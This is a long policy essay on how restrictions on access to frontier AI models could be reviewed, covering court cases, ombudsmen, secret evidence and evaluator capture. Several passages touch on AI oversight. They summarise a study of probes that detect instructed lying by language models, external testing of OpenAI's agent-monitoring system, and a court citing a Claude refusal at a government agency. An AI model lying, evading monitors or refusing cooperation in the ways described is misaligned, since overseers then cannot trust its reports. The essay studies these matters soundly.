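Claims that officials exceeded their powers are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed to consider whether the department had exceeded its powers. But the company could not show, as it was required to, that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

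Critics of the June order had two good legal arguments. They argued that using a hosted model is not an export, and that Commerce had skipped the process Congress set for controlling emerging technologies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, either argument might have been enough to overturn the order. But under the test in *Changji Esquel*, the government could win by showing that the law was unclear. It could also answer the second argument by relying on the regulation on military-intelligence users, the other power cited in the letter.

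Constitutional claims have had some success against export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, argued that he should not need a licence to publish encryption source code. In 1999 two of the three appeals judges on his case held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. But the court withdrew their ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the litigation ended in 2003 without settling the constitutional question.

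### Legion LegalTech's suit

Legion, one of Anthropic's customers, challenged the June order in court, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not bring a challenge itself. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Although Legion is American, its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, so it would have lost some access even if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones.

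Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors. A court is more likely to grant an injunction before trial if money could not repair the damage later.

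Anthropic stayed out of the case. When The Next Web asked for comment, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it to resolve the matter. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, leaving customers, who know less about the evidence, to sue.

A week after Legion sued, the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Had Legion continued, the government would probably have asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to happen again to the same claimant. An 18-day shutdown is short enough, and to show that another was likely, Legion could have cited the warning by Commerce's export-control chief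 that his bureau still had tools to limit the spread of models. But once its software works again, a small company has little reason to pay lawyers to settle the law for others.

### Anthropic's suit in California

Anthropic had already sued the government over a different decision. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military uses of its Claude models. The government was refusing to buy Anthropic's models, not stopping the company from offering them, so the designation was not an access decision. But the resulting cases show how judges treat a security rationale when they can see the file behind it.

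Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

The California case moved quickly at first. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a claimant until the court decides the case. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she suspended it for seven days so that the government could appeal. Anthropic waited 17 days for the injunction and another week for it to take effect. If it had sued on the day of the June order and a judge had worked at the same pace, the injunction would have been granted one day before Commerce lifted the controls and taken effect only after they had ended.

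Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A judge can grant summary judgment, a decision without a trial, when the important facts are not in dispute. The statute in her case allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. He must first consult the relevant officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

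Lin found the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, after President Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures on social media on 27 February. The department did not explain in the record which less intrusive measures it had considered.

The memorandum's main technical claim also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers tested every new version before approving it. The government did not rebut it and backed away from the claim.

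Lin also compared the government's stated fear with its conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which implied that the company was essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work. She concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic.

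The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the statute and was arbitrary and capricious. Anthropic lost on one broader claim, that the measures violated the separation of powers.

Lin needed little technical expertise for most of this. She checked dates, looked for findings that the law required, and read what officials had written to each other. A judge could review a restriction on a model in the same way, for example by asking why the Commerce Department was ready on 26 June to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations but not to restore the more heavily guarded Fable 5. The department would have had to explain, and it might have had a good reason, since it had vetted those organisations.

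### The D.C. Circuit

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court agreed to hear the case quickly but did not decide it until 25 September, when it ruled for the government by two votes to one.

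The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that someone might sabotage a product, maliciously add a function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should also imply malice. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude in the ordinary sense of the word whenever it trained the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant.

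The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge thought the second statute, like the first, required malicious intent.

The two courts also interpreted some of the same facts differently. The majority relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, apparently a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The majority took the refusal as evidence that Claude might fail to cooperate during a military operation. Lin had found that Anthropic promptly helped to fix the problem and that nothing suggested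 the agency had suspected malice.

The disagreement was sharper on the constitutional questions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority excused the lack of a hearing because of urgency, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public criticism and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failure of the contract talks. The firm, which advises contractors affected by the ruling, points out that this contradicts Lin's finding of retaliation.

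| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary relief | Granted after 17 days | Refused after 30 days |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic after 171 days | For the government after 200 days |
| Effect | First designation void | Second designation still in force |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Government's appeal against the March injunction still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in November |

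On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one has a good chance because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

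A developer that challenged an export-control order would start from a weaker position than Anthropic had in California. Lin's findings that the designation was arbitrary and violated the statute rested on the APA, which would not apply. Her findings on retaliation and due process rested on the Constitution, so a developer could still bring such claims. But they would mainly help a developer that had quarrelled with the government in public, because a company restricted through an official's carelessness would have no retaliation to prove.

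The D.C. Circuit's approach would especially favour the government in a case about a dangerous model. If it is reasonable to fear that a supplier's good-faith restrictions might one day disrupt an operation, it is also reasonable to fear that a working jailbreak might help an attacker. A court that stopped there would approve almost any restriction based on a genuine jailbreak report, even if the jailbreak added little danger.

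One advantage of courts is that outsiders can file briefs as "friends of the court" without being parties to the case. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic received supporting briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, several trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. A reviewer of access decisions could accept similar briefs to hear from rival developers' engineers, who know the technology but don't work for either side.

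### When the developer itself refuses

None of these claims helps a user when a developer denies them access on its own initiative. The APA applies to government agencies, and the constitutional rights to free speech and due process restrain the government, not private companies. An excluded user has to bring a claim under contract, discrimination or competition law.

A paying customer whom the developer cuts off may have a contract claim, but the terms of online services usually allow the provider to suspend access and limit its liability if it does so wrongly. An applicant that was never given access has no contract to enforce. Discrimination law covers refusals based on characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and in some places nationality, but it does not stop a developer from preferring large companies to small ones, or customers it already knows to new ones.

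Competition law comes closest to a general right of access, because it sometimes requires a powerful company to deal with others. American courts start from the principle that companies can choose their customers. A refusal breaks the Sherman Act, the country's main monopoly law, only if the company has monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, and uses the refusal to gain or protect that power.

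*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is one of the few cases in which a claim over a refusal to deal with a competitor succeeded. A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. Its willingness to give up profitable sales suggested that it aimed to weaken a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Lower courts now generally look for evidence that the defendant ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, and that ending it makes sense only as a way to harm competition.

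A hospital that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing would meet almost none of the requirements for an antitrust claim. It had no earlier access to Mythos Preview, it does not compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic had a plausible reason for limiting access other than suppressing rivals. A security company that sold its own tool for finding flaws would have a somewhat better case, particularly if it lost earlier access when Anthropic launched a competing product. Courts are stricter when several companies agree to exclude a competitor. If Glasswing's members had helped decide which of their rivals could join, an excluded rival could challenge that agreement in court, but by the known accounts, Anthropic chose the members itself.

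European law is more demanding of dominant companies. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company has to share such a facility only if refusing would probably eliminate all competition in the market from the company requesting access, the facility is indispensable to that company, and the refusal has no objective justification. The newspaper lost because it could deliver its papers in other ways. When the facility is protected by intellectual property, the courts have also asked whether the refusal would prevent a new product that customers want.

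The court relaxed the second condition in *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025). Google had declined to make an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The judges held that an applicant need not prove indispensability if the dominant company built its platform for outsiders to use, but that the company can still refuse access that would endanger the platform's security or integrity. An excluded European company could argue that Anthropic built Mythos for others to use, since it had already admitted dozens of organisations. Anthropic would reply that it was protecting security. The result is hard to predict because Anthropic's concern would be harm to other people's systems, while the court was considering harm to the platform itself.

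One advantage of the European test is that the dominant company has to prove its justification. Anthropic would have to produce evidence of the danger, and the authority could ask whether a narrower restriction would be enough. An excluded company can also complain to a competition authority, which investigates at its own expense. But the Android Auto case took more than six years from the developer's first request to the court's ruling.

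Competition law is also least useful against needless restrictions. To show that a developer is dominant, the applicant must usually argue that no other model is an adequate substitute. That argument supports the developer's best reason for restricting the model, which is that nothing else on sale is as capable. If other models are nearly as good, the restriction may be pointless, but the applicant can buy one of them and so loses its legal claim.

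### What an ombudsman can do

Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman in 1809 to supervise officials on parliament's behalf. Many countries have since copied the office, and some industries have their own versions. A complainant pays nothing and does not need a lawyer. The ombudsman can obtain the relevant files. It decides whether the organisation acted fairly and competently, and publishes at least some of its findings. The organisation can usually reject the findings.

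The British parliamentary ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, has strong powers to investigate but cannot force the government to follow her recommendations. She has the same power as a High Court judge to demand documents and question witnesses. In March 2024 the office recommended compensation for women whom the government had told too late about a rise in their state pension age. That December, ministers accepted that officials had handled the matter badly and apologised, but refused to pay.

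The office's governing law excludes action that a minister has authorised to protect the security of the state, so a British minister who restricted a frontier model on security grounds could probably keep the decision out of the ombudsman's reach. The United States has no general ombudsman for the federal government. Congress could create one for access decisions, but the law would have to cover security decisions expressly and give the office staff cleared to see secret evidence, which courts sometimes handle in closed hearings.

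### Binding and non-binding dispute bodies

An ombudsman for AI developers would resemble the bodies that settle disputes between customers and private companies. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is among the strongest of these because it can make decisions that bind banks and insurers. A customer first complains to the company, which normally has eight weeks to reply. A caseworker then gives an initial view, and either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. If the customer accepts that decision, the company must comply. A customer who rejects it can still go to court.

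The service decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances", taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. This standard is broader than a court's, so an ombudsman can find a harsh decision unfair even if the contract allowed it and a judge would have to uphold it. The service can award several hundred thousand pounds or tell a company to put things right in other ways.

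The European Union chose a weaker model for social media. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, national regulators certify independent bodies to settle disputes over decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. A user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Platforms must engage with the body in good faith, but its decisions don't bind them.

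| | Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | Article 21 bodies (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Consumers, small businesses and small charities | Users of online platforms, and people who report content |
| Standard | What is fair and reasonable | Mainly the platform's own rules and the law |
| Does the decision bind the company? | Yes, if the customer accepts it | No |
| Caseload | About 306,000 new complaints in the year to March 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok reviewed in the first half of 2025 |
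| Outcome | Found for the customer in roughly a third of cases | Overturned the platform in 52% of closed cases |

The caseload figures, which come from the Financial Ombudsman Service and the European Commission, do not show that the European bodies are tougher on companies. British customers can submit weak complaints for free, and a surge of similar claims about car loans raised the total. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body set up with money from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, reported overturning platforms' decisions in about three quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. Many of these were default rulings for the user because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

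Deciding in the applicant's favour by default is a good way to deal with a company that withholds evidence, but it is safer when the dispute is over a deleted post than when it is over a model that can break into computers. If a developer failed to send a file, an AI ombudsman could presume that the refusal of access was unfair and publish that finding, but it could not sensibly give the applicant access for that reason.

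Neither system would handle disputes over frontier models as it stands. The British service deals only with financial companies. Article 21 covers online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. A developer that offers a model to vetted organisations is probably not running such a platform. A new body could combine the British standard and binding decisions with the European deadline. It would also need to accept larger complainants, because the British service excludes charities with an income of £6.5 million or more, and most universities earn far more than that.

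### A university that is refused access

Suppose a security laboratory at an American university applies for access to Mythos 5 to study flaws in hospital equipment. Anthropic refuses in one line and gives no reason. The university believes that Anthropic has given similar laboratories access.

To go to court, the university must first work out whom to sue. Since July 2026, Anthropic has reportedly needed government approval for the organisations it admits, so the refusal may have come from officials. If the university sues the government, it must show that officials caused the refusal and that a ruling would help. The government would argue that the university lacks standing because Anthropic could still refuse it for other reasons, even if the judge found that officials had acted unlawfully. If officials had relied on export controls, the university could not use the Administrative Procedure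 Act and would have to show that they violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers.

If the university sues Anthropic instead, its case is even weaker. It has no contract with Anthropic, does not compete with it, and has no earlier course of dealing with it. Being a university is also not a protected characteristic. A judge would probably dismiss the case before Anthropic had to disclose its admission criteria or the names of the laboratories it had accepted, so the university would not learn why it was refused.

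A European university could complain to a competition authority, but would still have to show that Anthropic was dominant. It would also have less protection against the American government, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

An ombudsman with the British service's powers would first ask Anthropic for the university's application, the criteria in force at the time and the applications of comparable laboratories. These might show that Anthropic had refused because the university let students use shared accounts, which would make misuse hard to trace. In that case the ombudsman would uphold the refusal, but the university would know what to fix before it applied again.

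The file might equally show that Anthropic had accepted another laboratory with the same weakness. The ombudsman could then find the refusal unfair and tell Anthropic to decide again, applying the same criteria to both applicants. This would be safer than ordering immediate access, because Anthropic would still check the university's security. If the ombudsman's decision were only a recommendation, Anthropic could ignore it, but the ombudsman would already have published the inconsistency.

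The file might also contain an email from a government official asking Anthropic to leave the university out. An ombudsman with power only over companies could not make the official explain the email. If secrecy rules allowed, though, the ombudsman could tell the university about it, and the university would then know which defendant to name in court.

An ombudsman would struggle most if Anthropic had a consistent rule against giving any university access to Mythos 5. With no uneven treatment to correct, the ombudsman's caseworker would have to decide whether the rule itself was reasonable. That depends on how dangerous the model would be in a typical university laboratory, and a caseworker trained to compare files would need outside testers to find out.

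## Secret evidence and what a reviewer has to see

An ombudsman could settle the university's complaint only by reading Anthropic's files, and every other kind of reviewer would need similar evidence. Much of it is secret, often for good reason. Courts and auditors have methods for reaching decisions based on evidence that one side cannot see, but people who work with these methods have found serious faults in them.

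### What belongs in the file

A reviewer has to know whether the model is as dangerous as the decision-maker claims, and whether the restriction gives the right people access. The evidence on these two questions is sensitive in different ways.

| Evidence | What a reviewer could learn from it | Why the owner might keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and full transcripts | How often the model succeeded, and how much help testers gave it | Dangerous to spread if they contain working exploits |
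| The model, with and without its safeguards | Whether a jailbreak unlocks anything that other models lack | Dangerous to spread, and a trade secret |
| Admission criteria and the list of admitted users | Whether the developer had a rule and followed it | Customers' confidentiality; sometimes only embarrassment |
| Refused applications | Whether similar applicants got different answers | Applicants' confidentiality; sometimes only embarrassment |
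| Internal papers on commercial effects | Whether the developer expected to profit from the restriction | Trade secrets such as prices and sales plans; often embarrassment |
| Government threat assessments | What officials knew when they acted | May be classified, especially if they draw on intelligence |

Some of these reasons stop applying over time. An exploit is much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, so a transcript that a developer rightly withheld in April may be fit to publish in October. The most valuable trade secrets, such as a model's architecture and training methods, are seldom relevant to whether a hospital should have access to the model.

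Embarrassing documents are harder to deal with because their owner will usually give another reason for withholding them. Suppose a developer wrote its admission criteria a week after choosing its partners. Disclosing the dates would not help an attacker or a competitor, but the developer could still mark the document confidential. The reviewer should therefore read the document and decide whether the label is justified.

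Developers have already shown some outsiders this kind of material. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it got the unredacted text, written answers and interviews with key employees. It also got a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). An internal critique would be especially useful in reviewing a restriction, because employees who had opposed the restriction would know its weak points.

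A reviewer also needs time to use the evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat time as a separate part of an evaluator's access, alongside access to the model and information about it. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word.

### How much access is enough?

Developers resist giving outsiders deep access to their models, so it matters whether a reviewer can manage with less. The November study by Goyal and colleagues is an attempt to measure this. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources:

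- Access: the probe saw the model's final answer, then also the numerical scores behind it, then also the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.
- Data: the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use.
- Computing power: the size of the probe, in parameters.

They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices and drew contour lines through the combinations that gave equally good audits. An auditor can make up for having less of one resource with more of another where a line slopes, but where it runs parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis does not help.

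In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. One would expect deeper access to help little, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's predictions, which the auditor can already see.

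In the manipulation task, probes had to detect when a developer reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

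The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to detect when a model gave a false answer, as instructed, to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

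Thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing layer, and on Mistral, one of the four models, extra data could make up for it fully. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But even with the most data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, and extra data often slightly lowered scores on those lies.

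Given these results, a reviewer can ask for many more transcripts if a developer will not give access to a model's internals. This would be a poor substitute if the developer might have tampered with the evidence, because a reviewer who received only pass or fail results would have little chance of noticing. It would be safer for the reviewer to run the tests itself.

The figures do not carry over to reviews of access decisions. The classifiers in two of the tasks had only five inputs, and the language models were open-weight ones answering benchmark questions. None of the tasks involved judging whether a restriction was justified. The researchers also knew the right answer in every case and used those answers to train and score the probes. Nobody has a set of restrictions known to be justified or unjustified, so nobody could train a probe to tell them apart.

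### Cleared reviewers and reading rooms

The simplest way to handle classified evidence is to appoint reviewers with security clearance. The government investigates their backgrounds, then lets them read what they need and can prosecute them if they disclose it. Vetting can take months, so this suits a standing panel better than one that recruits experts for each dispute.

Requiring reviewers to hold security clearances lets the government under review decide who can serve. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and American judges rarely question a refusal. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he regarded as hostile. A panel reviewing a Commerce Department order could lose its members in the same way. Clearance rules also exclude most foreign nationals, including many leading AI researchers.

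A confidentiality agreement usually protects a company's secrets, sometimes together with a secure reading room where reviewers can study material but cannot take copies away. METR and Redwood Research worked under similar conditions at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

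*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. METR had trouble with AI-written analyses after the Hugging Face attack, which is a good reason to use AI summaries only as a last resort.

Reading rooms stop leaks, but the owner still chooses what material goes into them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's November agreements on this point. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms quoted in the article come from Apollo's own announcement.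 A reviewer with legal powers could demand particular documents, but would first need a complete index to know which ones to request.

### Closed hearings and special advocates

A reading room helps the reviewer but not the person challenging the decision, who still cannot answer evidence they have not seen. British courts try to solve this problem with special advocates.

Tomkins's *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* describes how the country's courts handle sensitive evidence. Under the older rule of public interest immunity, a judge can keep a document out of the case, so neither side can rely on it. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended a different method, the closed material procedure, to ordinary civil claims. Under this procedure, the government can rely on secret evidence without showing it to the other party.

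The judge hears the secret part of the case without the excluded party or its lawyers. The attorney general appoints a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to represent that party's interests. The advocate can question the government's witnesses, challenge its evidence and argue that more of it is safe to disclose. The advocate can talk freely with the party before reading the secret material, but afterwards needs the court's permission to discuss the case with it. The party can still send the advocate written messages.

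The UK government defends the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security, because it lets judges consider evidence they might otherwise have to exclude. Under the older rule, a claimant could lose only because the judge had excluded the document that would have proved the claim.

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from the special advocates, 33 of whom made a joint submission to an official review in 2021. Between them, the 33 had worked on every case under the 2013 Act, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). Special advocates have long complained that they cannot take proper instructions once they know the secret case, and that they have little practical means of calling expert witnesses.

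Both problems would be worse in a dispute over an AI model. If a special advocate had represented Anthropic in June, the advocate would naturally have wanted to ask Anthropic's engineers, after reading the Commerce Department's assessment, whether the jailbreak could do what officials believed, but the rules would have prevented this. An AI panel could reduce the problem by giving each special advocate a technical expert who has security clearance and works for neither side.

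It could also require the government to give the excluded party the gist of the case against it. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which severely limited his freedom, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct his advocate effectively. Later rulings did not extend this right to every kind of case. For a developer, a useful gist would include the capability a jailbreak unlocked and how officials had tested it, but not the technique.

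The British government has also been slow to deal with complaints. The 2013 Act required a review as soon as practicable after the procedure's first five years, which ended in June 2018. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, did not begin the review until February 2021 and finished that December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. The Society of Conservative Lawyers, a group affiliated with the party then in power, complained that ministers had not adequately explained the delay in appointing him.

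Ministers did not respond to Ouseley's report until May 2024. The month before, 25 special advocates had told the attorney general they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects, The Pensive Quill (2024) reported. Staffing and training were among the disputed issues. An AI panel that relied on a small group of cleared advocates would be equally vulnerable, because nobody could test the secret evidence for the excluded party if those advocates refused to serve.

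### Public summaries

The public needs some account of a secret review. After a closed hearing, a British judge can give an open judgment for everyone and a closed one containing the sensitive reasoning. A reviewer of access decisions could likewise publish its ruling, a list of the kinds of evidence it saw, and the reasons that are safe to disclose.

A summary is less reliable when the party with the secrets writes it. McNamara, Lock and Hamzi (2014) compared the justice secretary's first report on closed hearings with public information in *Closed Material Proceedings Under the Justice and Security Act* and found inconsistencies. More material came to light after they published, and the ministry told them that their work would inform its future reports. They could check the report only because some facts about the cases were already public. The White House would not disclose the contents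 of its framework for testing AI models, so outsiders had no official account to check.

An outsider who has read the unredacted version of a report can provide a better safeguard. METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR had less reason than Anthropic to hide an awkward passage.

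### Who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But in private negotiations both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 13 October). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

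The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Applying that bar to whole organisations would have limited the choice of evaluators, since few organisations can do this work and METR now has agreements with both companies. Barring only individual staff would protect most secrets and limit that choice less.

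Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports but said it normally redacted confidential information.

A company's trade secrets can also be evidence of a model's risk, so it matters who decides what to remove and whether readers are told about the removals. The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with Anthropic's tiers, which Reuters described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

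| Arrangement (2026) | The developer's control over the text | What the evaluator can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's summer test of OpenAI's monitoring | Full 61-page report stayed private; OpenAI could redact the public summary | Could not disclose them independently |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Anthropic must approve publication | No published right to challenge them |
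| Anthropic's upper tiers, including METR | No approval needed; Anthropic can require certain redactions | Can challenge them publicly |
| Apollo's four months at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Can explain how they affect the conclusions |

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

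That rule could suppress important evidence in a review of a restriction. For example, an employee might reveal that the sales department had drawn up the list of approved users. If no document recorded this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, the public would learn that something was missing but not that it concerned the sales department.

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has separately proposed private interviews with staff and timely publication. A reviewer of access decisions should also be free to publish its conclusion even when the evidence must stay secret. For example, a finding that other models on sale can already do what a restricted one does would embarrass the developer but give an attacker very little help.

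## How reviewers are captured and what prevents it

A reviewer that sees all the evidence and can publish what it likes may still be captured by one side, usually without bribery. Reviewers depend on developers and governments for money, careers, access to models and computing power, and any of these can affect their judgement.

### How influence reaches a reviewer

Companies usually hire their own auditors and can choose more agreeable ones next time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake. AI reviewers face the same problem. Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded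 evaluation, and Meta's Oversight Board will eventually need more funding from Meta.

Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company under review. Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. A young evaluator who publicly embarrasses a laboratory may be offending one of a few likely employers.

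A reviewer that refuses fees still needs models to test and computers to test them on. Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway, and academics rely on corporate partnerships to use it, which influences the questions they ask. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI but used the company's computing credits. Credits are less worrying than fees because they do not enrich anyone, but a developer could still end a project by withdrawing them.

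Some reviewers come to think like the people they review. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In AI, a shared outlook could easily bias reviewers towards restrictions. An evaluator who has spent years looking for dangerous capabilities may readily believe a developer that claims to have found one, even if the developer has never paid them.

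Governments can influence reviewers through appointments, budgets and direct orders. CAISI, for example, is part of the department that issued the June order, and Rasser notes that the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at any time.

### Which way capture pushes

A captured reviewer of access decisions could keep a model from the public just as easily as it could let a company do as it likes. A developer that profits from exclusive access wants the reviewer to confirm that the model is dangerous. The developer's rivals want the model stopped. A government that uses the model for its own operations may want to keep it scarce.

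The same developer can want opposite findings within a few months. Anthropic may have been right both to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to oppose the government's order in June, but an auditor who depended on its fees would have had a reason to exaggerate the danger of Mythos Preview in the first case and to play down the jailbreak of Fable in the second.

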